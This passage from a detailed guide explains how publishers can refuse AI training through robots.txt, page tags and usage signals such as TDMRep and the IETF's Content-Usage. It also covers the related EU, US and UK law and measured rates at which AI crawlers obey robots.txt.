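The shared name might also change. Kelley's document is an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF, and it expires in May 2027. An IETF working group has been trying for nearly two years to agree on an official way to express such preferences. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) argues that the four companies' announcements, and much of the press coverage, left out how the announcements relate to that unfinished work. Adding the group now takes three lines, so most publishers have little reason to wait, except those whose sites rely on Microsoft's older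 tags.

### Microsoft's page tags

Microsoft has had no control token of its own in robots.txt. Publishers who wanted to stay in Bing but out of its AI products have had to put a tag in the HTML of each page:

```
<meta name="bingbot" content="noarchive">
```

The `noarchive` tag was originally an instruction to search engines not to offer readers a stored copy of a page. Microsoft later extended it and the similar `nocache` tag to AI. Search Engine Journal reports that under Bing's 2026 guidelines, `noarchive` keeps a page out of answers by Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, while `nocache` limits Copilot to the page's address, title and snippet. Microsoft has also treated both tags as limits on AI training, so publishers could not refuse training without restricting Copilot's answers too. A tag has the advantage of applying to a single page, but Bingbot has to fetch the page to read it.

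Microsoft's replacement separates training from grounding. The shared name in robots.txt will cover training across a site, and new page-level settings will cover training and grounding individually. As of early December 2026, Microsoft has announced these controls but doesn't yet honour them. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, gives the timetable:

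- **15 December 2026:** sites that still use the old tags can set a temporary grounding preference in Bing Webmaster Tools.
- **1 February 2027:** Microsoft starts honouring the new preferences as it crawls.
- **1 March 2027:** deadline for sites with the old tags to set new preferences if they want to keep their restrictions.
- **30 September 2027:** the temporary preferences expire.

Sites that move to the new preferences gradually could lose protection. Sasson reports that once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it will ignore every `noarchive` and `nocache` tag there. The shared robots.txt group appears to count as a new preference. If so, a publisher who adds only this group would refuse training but open every tagged page to Copilot's answers. Publishers who want to stay out of those answers should record the temporary preference after 15 December and convert all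 their tagged pages before adding the shared group.

### Listing names or refusing everyone

A publisher can also put `Disallow: /` in the `*` group and create a separate group for the search crawlers it wants to admit. This refuses a new training crawler from its first visit, even if the publisher has never heard of it. It also refuses new search engines, web archives, university projects and the programs that generate link previews, unless the publisher admits them. Listing the crawlers to refuse is generally better for an author who wants to be found. Refusing crawlers by default suits a site whose readers already know the address, such as a course page or a club's newsletter.

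Even with a general refusal, the file should list the control tokens by name. The `*` group can't match the shared training preference, and an explicit line for Google-Extended or Applebot-Extended makes clear that the refusal applies to that token. Parsers also match names differently. The parser Mehri and colleagues used applied a group for Applebot to Applebot-Extended as well, whereas a strict reading of the standard treats the two as separate.

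Lists of crawler names go out of date. Anthropic once used the names Claude-Web and Anthropic-AI, which Search Engine Journal describes as deprecated. A file that lists only those names doesn't refuse ClaudeBot.

Many lists are also incomplete. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined sites in five European countries. Among sites that refused AI crawlers by name, the share listing only one operator's crawlers ranged from 20% in Poland to 42% in Slovakia. The share refusing CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland, so many of the others may let Common Crawl copy their pages.

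Publishers can save work by using ai.robots.txt, a list maintained by volunteers on GitHub. It provides a ready-made robots.txt file and matching rules for common web servers, and publishers can subscribe to notices of new versions. The list also includes AI search crawlers and user-triggered fetchers, so anyone who copies it whole also asks to be left out of AI search. Cloudflare's *Bot reference* sorts the best-known names into crawlers, search and assistants, which can help publishers decide which entries to delete. A copied list goes out of date, so publishers should either automate the update or check it every few months.

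### When a platform writes the file

Many authors can't edit robots.txt because a blogging service or shop platform generates it. Someone who publishes at `platform.com/name` has no file of their own, since crawlers look for robots.txt only at the root of the host. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that robots.txt is an incomplete solution, partly because many creators don't control the websites where their work appears.

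An author in this position can still read the file by adding `/robots.txt` to the site's main address in a browser. If the file doesn't list the training crawlers, the platform's settings may include a way to refuse them. Euronews (2024) found simple switches against AI crawling at Squarespace and Substack, and options at Tumblr and WordPress to prevent sharing with third parties. An option about sharing may control only what the platform gives to AI companies and have no effect on crawlers. Reopening robots.txt after changing a setting shows whether the file changed.

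Some services refuse AI crawlers by default. On the Polish shop platform IdoSell, merchants who want to appear in chatbots' answers have to turn the refusal off. Content delivery networks can also write a site's robots.txt file, as Cloudflare does for customers who turn on its managed version.

If the platform offers no setting, the author may be able to add page-level tags, though few AI companies have committed to reading them. Otherwise, the author can accept the platform's policy or move to a host that allows a custom file. Moving protects only what crawlers haven't already collected. Anthropic says a refusal of ClaudeBot applies to a site's future materials.

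### How many sites refuse, and who decided

Lawenda's study shows how much these platform decisions matter. In October 2026, Lawenda crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain in lists drawn mainly from Common Crawl's recent crawls, and reached 3,445,751 sites. A site counted as opting out if it barred a named AI crawler from the whole site or declared in another recognised form that its content was not for training. The share of sites opting out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

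Lawenda then compared each file with the templates that platforms use. Defaults set by platforms and hosting companies accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, and for 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Most site owners had left the default alone, whichever way it was set:

| Service | Opt-out setting | Share of its sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell | On unless the owner changes it | 95.2% |
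| Shoptet, a Czech shop platform | On unless the owner changes it | 60% to 67% in its three main markets |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off unless the customer turns it on | 0.3% to 2.1% |
| Squarespace | Off unless the owner turns it on | 0.2% |

Shoptet accounts for most of the high Czech and Slovak figures. Archived copies of 25 of its shops show the opt-out appearing on 23 between August and September 2026, which suggests a single software release. Without the largest source of opt-outs in each country, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%. Shoptet's default is weaker than refusing crawlers by name. It adds a Content Signal, a line stating that the content is not for training, but still lets crawlers fetch the pages.

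Few owners appear to write a refusal themselves. After grouping files that differed only in trivial details, Lawenda found that between 0.23% and 0.44% of sites had an opt-out file of their own. Some of those files probably came from generators too.

The lists miss some refusals because a site that blocks CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, rarely gets into Common Crawl's records. To measure the gap, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the complete Slovak registry. Of the 7,787 that responded, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list. The difference came from sites that refused CCBot. The true rates in the other countries are probably also higher than reported, but only Slovakia publishes the full registry needed to check.

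Sites in a ranking of the world's most popular opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as unranked sites in the same country. Among the 131 German sites in the top 10,000, the rate was 31.3%. This helps to explain why Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6% of the million most-visited sites refused GPTBot. Such figures are a poor guide to whether a small blog or shop is likely to have opted out.

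Companies that want attention seldom block training crawlers. Mehri and colleagues, who run a business measuring visibility in AI answers, could determine the robots.txt rules for 569 of the start-up sites they studied. Only 18 blocked a training crawler, and 15 of those allowed all the main AI search crawlers. GPTBot had its own group of rules in 98 files, but only 11 sites blocked it from any of the pages tested.

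## Reserving rights against training, and what the law makes of it

A rule in robots.txt controls whether a crawler may fetch a page, but not what its operator may do with the page afterwards. A publisher therefore can't use `Disallow` to admit a mixed-use crawler for search and refuse it for training. Control tokens such as Google-Extended let publishers make that distinction, but each token covers only one company. A usage signal is a machine-readable statement of what anyone who fetches the content may do with it.

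Such a statement can also have legal force in the EU, where copyright law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightholder has opted out in a suitable form. Lawyers call this opt-out a rights reservation. US law has no equivalent. The UK government proposed one but later backed away from it.

### The signals and who acts on them

| Signal | Proposed by | Where it goes | Example |
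|---|---|---|---|
| Content Signals | Cloudflare | robots.txt | `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no` |
| TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) | A community group at the web standards body W3C | Page, HTTP header or separate file | `<meta name="tdm-reservation" content="1">` |
| noai | DeviantArt, an art-sharing site | Page or HTTP header | `<meta name="robots" content="noai, noimageai">` |
| ai.txt | Spawning, a start-up | Separate file | `Disallow: *.txt` |
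| Really Simple Licensing (RSL) | A group of publishers and technology companies | robots.txt, linking to a licence file | `License: https://example.com/license.xml` |
| Content-Usage | An IETF working group | robots.txt or HTTP header | `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` |

An HTTP header is a line that the server sends with a page or file. Readers never see it, and it works for formats such as PDF and plain text that have no place for an HTML tag.

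Content Signals distinguish between search, training and `ai-input`, which covers grounding. A site that leaves one out expresses no preference about that use. Cloudflare's standard wording, which site owners can include as comments in robots.txt, describes any restriction as an express reservation of rights under the EU directive. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) classes the signals as unenforced preferences. However, Cloudflare can withdraw its "Verified" status from a crawler that abuses a newer version of the signals, which gives crawler operators some reason to comply.

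TDMRep was designed for the EU's rules on text and data mining (TDM). A site can reserve its rights with a value of 1 and link to its licensing terms. The case for using it is mainly legal, because the large AI developers direct publishers to robots.txt instead. Lawenda found that TDMRep was the main mechanism for at most 1.73% of opt-outs in any of the five countries studied.

The noai tag began in 2022 as a way for DeviantArt's users to keep their pictures out of training data, and no standards body has adopted it. By default, the image-downloading tool img2dataset skips files whose HTTP headers contain the tag, but this does little for text. Google's older `nosnippet` tag affects text, but only in search features. Google applies it to AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to *AI preferences and opt-out signals* from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

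Spawning designed ai.txt for programs that download files from an existing list of addresses and may never read robots.txt. The file lists the types of media that these programs should leave out of training data, and Spawning's tools check it. Other people use the same file name for different purposes. Lawenda found that the ai.txt files on many Slovak sites contained only a statement in ordinary language.

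RSL is for publishers who would accept training on the right terms. A line in robots.txt links to a file where the publisher can set a price, for example a fee each time a crawler fetches a page or a model uses it in an answer. This works only if the AI company chooses to read the file and pay.

Few publishers use these alternatives to robots.txt. Of the 504 publishers that IPTC checked, 194 blocked GPTBot in robots.txt, nine had a TDMRep file, three had an ai.txt file and two had an RSL licence. AI developers have made clearer commitments on the shared training preference, `__usage_ai-training`.

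Conditional permissions are harder to honour than plain refusals, even for a willing developer. Participants at the Internet Architecture Board's 2024 workshop pointed out that a general-purpose model can't set aside part of its training data for a particular task. As Nottingham and Krishnan explain, a developer can't apply a condition such as "no military uses" to one author's text after training, and would have to leave the text out or build a separate model.

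### The IETF's unfinished standard

An IETF working group called AI Preferences is trying to replace these signals with one standard. One of its two drafts defines a vocabulary for the uses a publisher can allow or refuse, and the other describes how to attach those preferences to content. Its charter excludes enforcement, so a finished standard would still depend on AI companies' cooperation or on the law.

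Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define three categories:

- `train-ai` covers using content to change the learned parameters of a generative model, meaning one that produces text, images or other content.
- `ai-use` covers giving content to such a model as input, unless the user supplied it directly.
- `search` covers applications whose main purpose is to direct people to the original content. It excludes AI-written summaries.

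Each preference can be `y`, `n` or absent. If a program receives conflicting statements about the same use, the refusal normally applies. The search category is an exception because it takes priority over the other two. A publisher who writes `search=y, train-ai=n` still allows a search engine to train models on the page, as long as it uses them only to run that kind of search.

Cloudflare's Content Signals use `ai-train=no`, while the IETF's Content-Usage uses `train-ai=n`, so the two are easy to confuse. Under the IETF draft, programs ignore unknown labels and treat any value other than `y` or `n` as no preference, so a site that writes `Content-Usage: train-ai=no` has not refused training.

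*Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) explains how the `Content-Usage` line works in robots.txt. The line can apply to a whole site or to one path, as in `Content-Usage: /ai-ok/ train-ai=y`. Each line belongs to a group, so a crawler that has its own group ignores a preference in the `*` group. A preference applies only to pages that the crawler may fetch. A change takes effect once the crawler has read the new robots.txt and fetched the page again.

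The group has agreed to treat fetching and use separately, but it has struggled to define the uses. Search is hard to define because search engines use and train AI models to rank results. A broad refusal of AI training could therefore remove a site from ordinary search.

Members also disagreed about whether to include a catch-all category. At an IETF interim meeting in June 2025 (*AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting*), one participant argued that EU rightholders needed a category roughly as broad as text and data mining in EU law. A catch-all would also cover uses that nobody has yet thought of. Opponents feared that it would restrict harmless or valuable tools, including screen readers and automatic captions. Participants had a similar dispute over a broad category for AI use at a meeting in London that July. Open Future (2026), a policy organisation where Keller works, describes the two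 positions as irreconcilable. The editors kept the category in the draft.

Because of these disagreements, the group's draft failed its last call, the stage at which members confirm that a draft is ready to move forward. An AI-generated summary of a November 2025 meeting, the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), describes the group as "back to square one", with its deadline moved to August 2026. Members then agreed to separate search from other AI output but could not agree on a catch-all. A later IETF *Session Summary* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the editors had removed the most contested terms to focus on a minimal standard.

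The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that most attendees preferred a definition of training that covered AI models in general, but the September draft covers only generative models. It also restores a category for AI use, which Keller and Thomson's April version lacked. A notice at the top states that the draft's contents do not reflect the group's consensus.

Meanwhile, the draft on attaching preferences had expired, because IETF drafts lapse after six months without an update and nobody had revised this one since October 2025. Illyes and Thomson revived it with a new version in August 2026, but the group missed its deadline that month for submitting both documents for approval. Lumar, which sells website-analysis software, knows of no use of Content-Usage beyond demonstrations by the people who wrote the proposal. Adding the line is easy, but a publisher shouldn't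 rely on it yet.

### The EU's right to opt out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns and trends. Article 4 lets anyone, including a commercial AI developer, copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose. Under Article 4(3), this permission applies unless the rightholder expressly reserves the use in a suitable way, such as by machine-readable means for works published online.

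Article 3 contains a separate exception for scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. Rightholders can't opt out of it, so a reservation may stop a company, but not a university, from mining an essay.

Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations made under Article 4(3). The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The act's recitals extend it to any model placed on the EU market, wherever it was trained. The European Commission is responsible for enforcing the duty, so an author seeking compensation would normally have to sue under national copyright law.

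A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet the duty. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to follow robots.txt, respect other suitable machine-readable protocols, not bypass paywalls, and provide a contact point for complaints. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Lawenda notes that signing doesn't prove compliance with copyright law, and that a reservation made by other appropriate means remains effective.

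Publishers still have no official list of accepted protocols. The Commission consulted on one from December 2025 to January 2026 but had not published it by October. Until it does, courts have to decide whether a particular signal counts under national laws that differ. German law accepts a reservation for online works only in machine-readable form. Poland also requires metadata, which makes it less certain that a line in robots.txt is enough. Slovak law requires no particular form.

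### What counts as machine-readable

| Court and date | Form of reservation | What the court concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court, September 2024 | Ordinary language | May be machine-readable, in a remark that did not decide the case |
| Amsterdam District Court, October 2024 | robots.txt refusing only certain AI crawlers | Insufficient |
| Budapest Court of Appeal, December 2024 | robots.txt | A machine-readable objection, in a case about search indexing |
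| Hamburg Higher Regional Court, December 2025 | Ordinary language | Insufficient in that case |

The Amsterdam ruling concerned a news-monitoring service that was not among the AI crawlers the publishers had listed. A file that blocks only GPTBot and ClaudeBot may therefore fail to reserve rights against everyone else. A general signal, such as a TDMRep tag, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the crawler's name.

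Both Hamburg rulings come from a dispute between Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer, and LAION, a non-profit that built a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. LAION had downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs from a picture agency's website, whose terms prohibited automated collection. The lower court suggested that software might now be able to understand a prohibition written in ordinary language. The legal scholar João Pedro Quintais considers this reading contrary to the directive's explanatory text.

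According to heise online's *AI Training*, the appeal court found the agency's wording insufficient. Lawenda reports more cautiously that the judges described the question as disputed and the requirement as open to any technology, and mentioned robots.txt and TDMRep among the forms under discussion. LAION had copied the photograph in 2021, before chatbots made it easy to interpret legal terms automatically, so the ruling leaves room to argue that the same wording would be machine-readable today.

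Kneschke would probably have lost even with a valid reservation. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the appeal court also allowed LAION to rely on the research exception. This weakens the opt-out, because a non-profit can build a dataset despite a reservation and publish it, and commercial developers could then download it. The developers would need their own legal basis for copying the works, but an author would have to discover the copying before challenging it.

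Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing in Kneschke's appeal for 3 September 2026, according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the decision. The decision could settle how German courts treat reservations of rights written in ordinary language, or it could rest on the research exception and leave that question open.

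It is also unclear who can make a reservation. The website's owner often isn't the author, and someone else may have written robots.txt. In Kneschke's case, the appeal court was willing to treat the agency's reservation as the photographer's own, because the agency held a licence from him. A default set by a shop platform is harder to attribute to the rightholder, and Lawenda considers its legal status open. Authors with their own sites can avoid this problem by setting the signal themselves and recording when they did.

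### Does the EU exception cover training at all?

A reservation under Article 4 matters most if the exception covers AI training. If it doesn't, developers may need permission even from authors who never opted out. The first case on generative AI to reach the EU's highest court, *Like Company v Google*, raises this question. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, accuses Google of training the Gemini models on its articles and reproducing those articles in Gemini's answers.

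On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he found no support for the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He also concluded that training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the press publishers' right covers.

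Szpunar nevertheless discusses training, but warns that some of his views on it are provisional. He thinks training involves copying protected works, and he rejects the argument that the three-step test, an international limit on copyright exceptions, requires a different reading of the mining exception. If the court eventually agrees that the exception covers training, the opt-out will become more important to European authors, because they will have no general right to be asked first.

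The Advocate General's opinion helps publishers more when a chatbot retrieves and reuses their articles in real time. This may infringe press publishers' rights, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, gives two examples: answers that let readers skip the article, and scraping past a paywall. The opinion doesn't bind the court, which has yet to rule.

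National courts have started to limit the mining exception. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court refused to apply the exception because keeping the lyrics in a trained model served no continuing mining purpose. An author whose text a model can repeat may therefore have a claim even without a reservation. Most authors will find such a claim difficult to make, since models rarely memorise an ordinary blog post word for word.

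### Fair use in the United States

US copyright law has no opt-out for AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the work's market. Three rulings from 2025 show that the outcome can depend heavily on the facts of the case.

In *Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence*, a judge in Delaware rejected Ross's fair use defence. Ross had copied material from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a competing search tool that was not generative. The judge counted possible harm to a market for AI training data against Ross. Ross appealed the decision.

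Two California judges reached different results in June. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over those copies. In *Kadrey v Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had produced too little evidence of harm to their sales. He added that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, particularly where a model could flood the market with competing works.

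None of these decisions depended on whether an author had opted out. A refusal might still help a publisher who sells licences, by showing that AI companies had a lawful way to obtain the text. But both Californian judges declined to count lost fees for training licences as market harm, while the Delaware judge accepted a similar argument. Trial rulings don't bind other courts, and an appeal can overturn them, so publishers should check for later decisions before relying on any of the three.

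### Is ignoring robots.txt a form of hacking?

Another US law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, prohibits circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. If robots.txt were such a measure, a publisher could sue a scraper for ignoring it without having to defeat a fair-use defence to copying.

Ziff Davis, whose websites include CNET and PCMag, argued that OpenAI circumvented an access control by ignoring robots.txt. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim in New York in December 2025, comparing robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, which doesn't control access to a lawn. Robots.txt doesn't require a crawler to supply a password or key, or take any other step, before loading a page, so the crawler has nothing to circumvent.

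The reasoning is consistent with the robots.txt standard, which states that its rules are not access authorisation. It also extends readily to the other usage signals, because they too leave the page open to anyone. A login or an active block gives a publisher a stronger argument, because a scraper has to get past it. In late 2025, Reddit and Google each sued scraping companies, alleging that the companies had unlawfully bypassed a Google system designed to stop automated searches.

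### Terms of service

A publisher can also prohibit training in a site's terms of service. In the EU, this can work alongside a reservation, because the directive doesn't stop contracts from overriding the general mining exception. Contracts can't override the research exception.

It is hard to show that a scraper agreed to a site's terms. Someone who opens an account and ticks a box has usually accepted a contract, but a crawler that loads a public page may never have requested the terms. US courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that are only linked at the bottom of a page.

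Two US rulings from 2024 show further obstacles. In *Meta v Bright Data*, a judge found that Meta's terms didn't prohibit a company from scraping public pages while logged out. In *X Corp v Bright Data*, another judge dismissed contract claims over the scraping of public posts, reasoning that X couldn't use a contract to create its own form of copyright over material that mostly belonged to its users. An author who owns the text is in a different position from X, but may still face the argument that federal copyright law overrides the contract.

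Terms of use matter more for members-only content, where every reader has to accept them. They can prohibit members from passing text to AI companies, and a breach gives the publisher a claim against a known person.

Few ordinary sites use terms to opt out. Lawenda estimates that between 0.005% and 0.092% of reachable sites in the five countries did so. Restrictions in terms of service are more common on large sites. Longpre and colleagues found that they covered 45% of the C4 corpus and often contradicted the same sites' robots.txt files.

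It isn't clear whether a site's terms of use or its machine-readable preferences should prevail when they conflict. At the IETF's April meeting, one participant proposed stating that the terms take priority. Others objected that a site writes its terms alone rather than negotiating them, and that the answer varies between countries. The group leaned towards leaving the question to existing law. Publishers can avoid the conflict by making their terms and preferences match.

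### The United Kingdom

As written, UK law is stricter than EU law. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows people with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. A contract can't remove this permission. There is no general exception for commercial analysis, so a company that copies protected text in the UK to train a commercial model normally needs a licence, even if the author hasn't opted out.

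In December 2024, the UK government proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's. Musicians, writers and publishers campaigned against it, and ministers backed away from the plan. Authors in the UK still have reason to publish a reservation, since EU law may apply to copying outside the UK and developers' crawlers don't usually treat British sites differently.

UK copyright law also offers limited protection because it covers only acts done in the UK. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. In November 2025, the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was itself an infringing copy, because the model didn't store Getty's pictures. Getty received permission to appeal on that point. Unless the ruling changes, a developer can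 reduce its exposure to UK copyright law by training abroad.

### Which signals to combine

A publisher who wants to stay in search but refuse training should keep the crawler names, control tokens and shared preference from the previous section. Two more lines in the general group of robots.txt add Cloudflare's signal and the IETF's:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
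Content-Usage: search=y, train-ai=n
```

Crawlers that don't recognise the new lines should ignore them. If the file has a separate group for a crawler that may fetch pages, such as a search crawler, the publisher should repeat both lines in that group.

Each page should also carry the TDMRep tag, `<meta name="tdm-reservation" content="1">`. Most blogging software lets the owner add it to every page through a theme or plug-in. For PDFs and plain text, the server can send the header `tdm-reservation: 1`. The tag and header give European publishers a general reservation that doesn't depend on a list of crawler names.

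A sentence reserving rights in ordinary language is worth adding even though courts disagree about its effect. It could read, "The author reserves all rights to text and data mining, including AI training, under Article 4(3) of Directive (EU) 2019/790." This sentence usually goes on the terms page, but a copy in the document is more likely to survive when someone republishes the text. RSL makes sense only for publishers who want to offer a paid licence, and noai and ai.txt add little for text.

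### What records to keep

A reservation helps in court only if the author can show that it was in place when the copying happened. That may be years before a dispute, as it was for the photograph that LAION downloaded in 2021. Useful records include:

- every version of robots.txt and the site's terms, with the dates on which they changed
- saved copies of important pages, including their HTML tags and HTTP headers
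- captures by an independent archive such as the Wayback Machine, since an opponent may question the publisher's own copies
- server logs showing when a crawler requested robots.txt and which pages it fetched afterwards, with its user agent and IP address
- drafts, publication dates and contracts that establish who owns the work
- correspondence with AI companies, including complaints sent through the code of practice's contact points

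Version-control software such as Git records changes to robots.txt and other site files automatically. Server logs need more attention because hosting companies often delete them within weeks. The logs also contain visitors' IP addresses, which EU law generally treats as personal data. A publisher can reduce the privacy risk by saving only the entries for crawlers and suspected scrapers.

Authors who might sue in the United States should consider registering their work with the US Copyright Office. Owners of American works generally have to register before they can sue. Early registration also lets authors claim statutory damages, which don't require proof of financial loss. The *Bartz* settlement covered only books that met registration deadlines, so many authors whose books were in the pirated collection received nothing. Bloggers can register up to 50 short online texts in one application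 if they published them within the same three-month period.

Evidence of collection is often the hardest to obtain, and it was missing in Like Company's case. The AI Act helps a little by requiring developers to publish a summary of their training content. Under the Commission's template, they must list the most heavily scraped domains, generally the top 10% by amount of content. This list may include a large newspaper but probably not a small blog.

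## Which crawlers obey robots.txt

A refusal in robots.txt, like most reservations of rights, works only if the crawler's operator chooses to follow it. Researchers can partly test compliance using a server's log. If a site refuses GPTBot and a program identifying itself as GPTBot requests a forbidden page, the log records the request. The log doesn't identify visitors that hide their identity, or show whether an AI company obtained the site's text from someone else. In the tests so far, most large developers' training crawlers have obeyed robots.txt, while programs that fetch pages for chatbot users often haven't.

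### What the operators promise

AI companies largely agree that their own crawlers should follow robots.txt, but they disagree about user-triggered fetchers.

| Operator | Stated policy for crawlers | Stated policy for user-triggered fetchers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Obey | Rules may not apply |
| Anthropic | Obey | Obey |
| Google | Obey | Generally ignore the file |
| Perplexity | Obey | Rules may not apply |
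| Meta | Obey | May bypass the file |
| Common Crawl | Obey | Not applicable |
| ByteDance | None published | None published |

The right-hand column for the first four companies follows PPC Land (2026), which compared their policies in August. Much of the rest of the table is based on documentation from 2025.

Until 9 December 2025, OpenAI promised in its documentation that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt. It now says the rules may not apply, because a person initiates each visit. In March 2026, Google added Google-Agent to its list of user-triggered fetchers and noted that such fetchers generally ignore robots.txt.

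The argument for this exemption is that a chatbot opening a page at someone's request acts much like a browser, which doesn't consult robots.txt when someone clicks a link. The argument against it is that the person may never see the page, in which case the publisher pays to serve it without getting a reader. A chatbot may also open more pages to answer a question than a person would.

ChatGPT-User's exemption matters less to an author who objects only to training, since OpenAI doesn't use that agent to gather training data. However, the text it fetches can become part of a conversation that is later used for training. Publishers who want to stay out of ChatGPT altogether can refuse both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User. OpenAI will then drop them from ChatGPT's search answers but may still fetch their pages when a user asks.

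Anthropic makes the broadest promise to obey robots.txt. TollBit, a company that monitors bots for publishers and sells tools to control them, reported in 2025 that Anthropic's bots also obey rules that block CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Publishers still have reason to name ClaudeBot, because policies change. Other companies don't make the same promise.

### Tests on researchers' own websites

The clearest evidence about training crawlers comes from Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*. They set up two small websites and used robots.txt to disallow every crawler on one, through the `*` group, and AI crawlers by name on the other. They linked to both sites from their own pages, then logged every request from September 2024 to March 2025.

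Nine AI crawlers visited the site unprompted. Seven obeyed robots.txt: Amazonbot, Applebot, CCBot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, Meta-ExternalAgent and OAI-SearchBot. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file but ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, although nobody on the team had asked ChatGPT to open the site.

The refusals were in place throughout the experiment, so no crawler could have been working from an older, more permissive robots.txt file. The team also checked visitors' IP addresses, which reduces the risk of blaming a company for an impostor using its crawler's name. However, 12 of the 21 crawlers on their list never visited, so the experiment provides no evidence about those. Crawler operators might also treat a large news site differently from two obscure test sites.

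The results were better than many authors would expect. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 203 professional artists, and 119 had never heard of robots.txt. After reading an explanation, 77% of those 119 doubted that AI companies would respect it.

Programs that fetch pages for chatbots did much worse. In November 2024, the team asked several chatbots to open the test sites. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant read robots.txt and stopped. The team then tried the 5,000 most popular apps in ChatGPT's store, many of which rely on outside companies to load web pages, and traced the resulting visits to 23 third-party crawlers. Only one obeyed robots.txt, 20 never requested it, one usually skipped it, and one requested it incorrectly because of a bug.

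Meta's documentation calls its user-triggered fetcher Meta-ExternalFetcher, but the team never saw that name in their logs during the experiment. Meta's assistant visited as Meta-ExternalAgent, the name Meta uses for its training crawler, or as FacebookExternalHit. A publisher who disallows Meta-ExternalAgent to prevent training may therefore also stop Meta's assistant from reading the site.

A later test of ChatGPT-User had a different result. For *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues (2025) ran a website whose robots.txt allowed ChatGPT-User everywhere except one directory. In March 2025, they asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in that directory. The log shows that ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt and then, within the same second, the forbidden page.

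OpenAI still promised at the time that ChatGPT-User would obey robots.txt. The crawler appears to have done so on Liu and colleagues' sites in November 2024, but not on Cui and colleagues' sites four months later. OpenAI may have changed the program in between. The difference may also be due to the sites' rules, since Liu and colleagues blocked everything and Cui and colleagues blocked only one directory. One logged visit isn't enough to determine the cause.

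Crawlers may be less likely to obey stricter rules. Seiden and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues as evidence that some scrapers respect only some of the rules in a file. Over 40 days, Kim and colleagues tried three increasingly strict robots.txt files and tracked 130 bots that declared their identity. Compliance fell as the rules tightened. Part of the drop could come from bots that never read robots.txt, since they can satisfy a lenient rule by accident but violate a total ban with the first page they fetch. The sample also covered many kinds of bot, so the result is weak evidence about any one company's training crawler.

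Sometimes a crawler fetches forbidden pages because the publisher made a mistake in robots.txt. Cui and colleagues found 74 sites that had written `Disallow: *` where they needed `Disallow: /`. A widely used program for reading robots.txt treats the mistaken line as permission to fetch everything. One of the sites was weather.com, whose publisher evidently meant to block GPTBot. Publishers who see in their logs that a crawler fetched a forbidden page should test their own file before accusing the crawler's operator.

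### What TollBit's percentages measure

AI bots appear to bypass robots.txt much more often on commercial websites than on the test sites. TollBit regularly publishes estimates of how often this happens on the sites it monitors.

| Period | What TollBit measured | Bypassing robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | Requests by all AI bots | 3.3% |
| April–June 2025 | Requests by all AI bots | 13.26% |
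| October–December 2025 | Requests by all AI bots | 30% |
| January–June 2026 | Identified page fetchers on European sites | About 15% |

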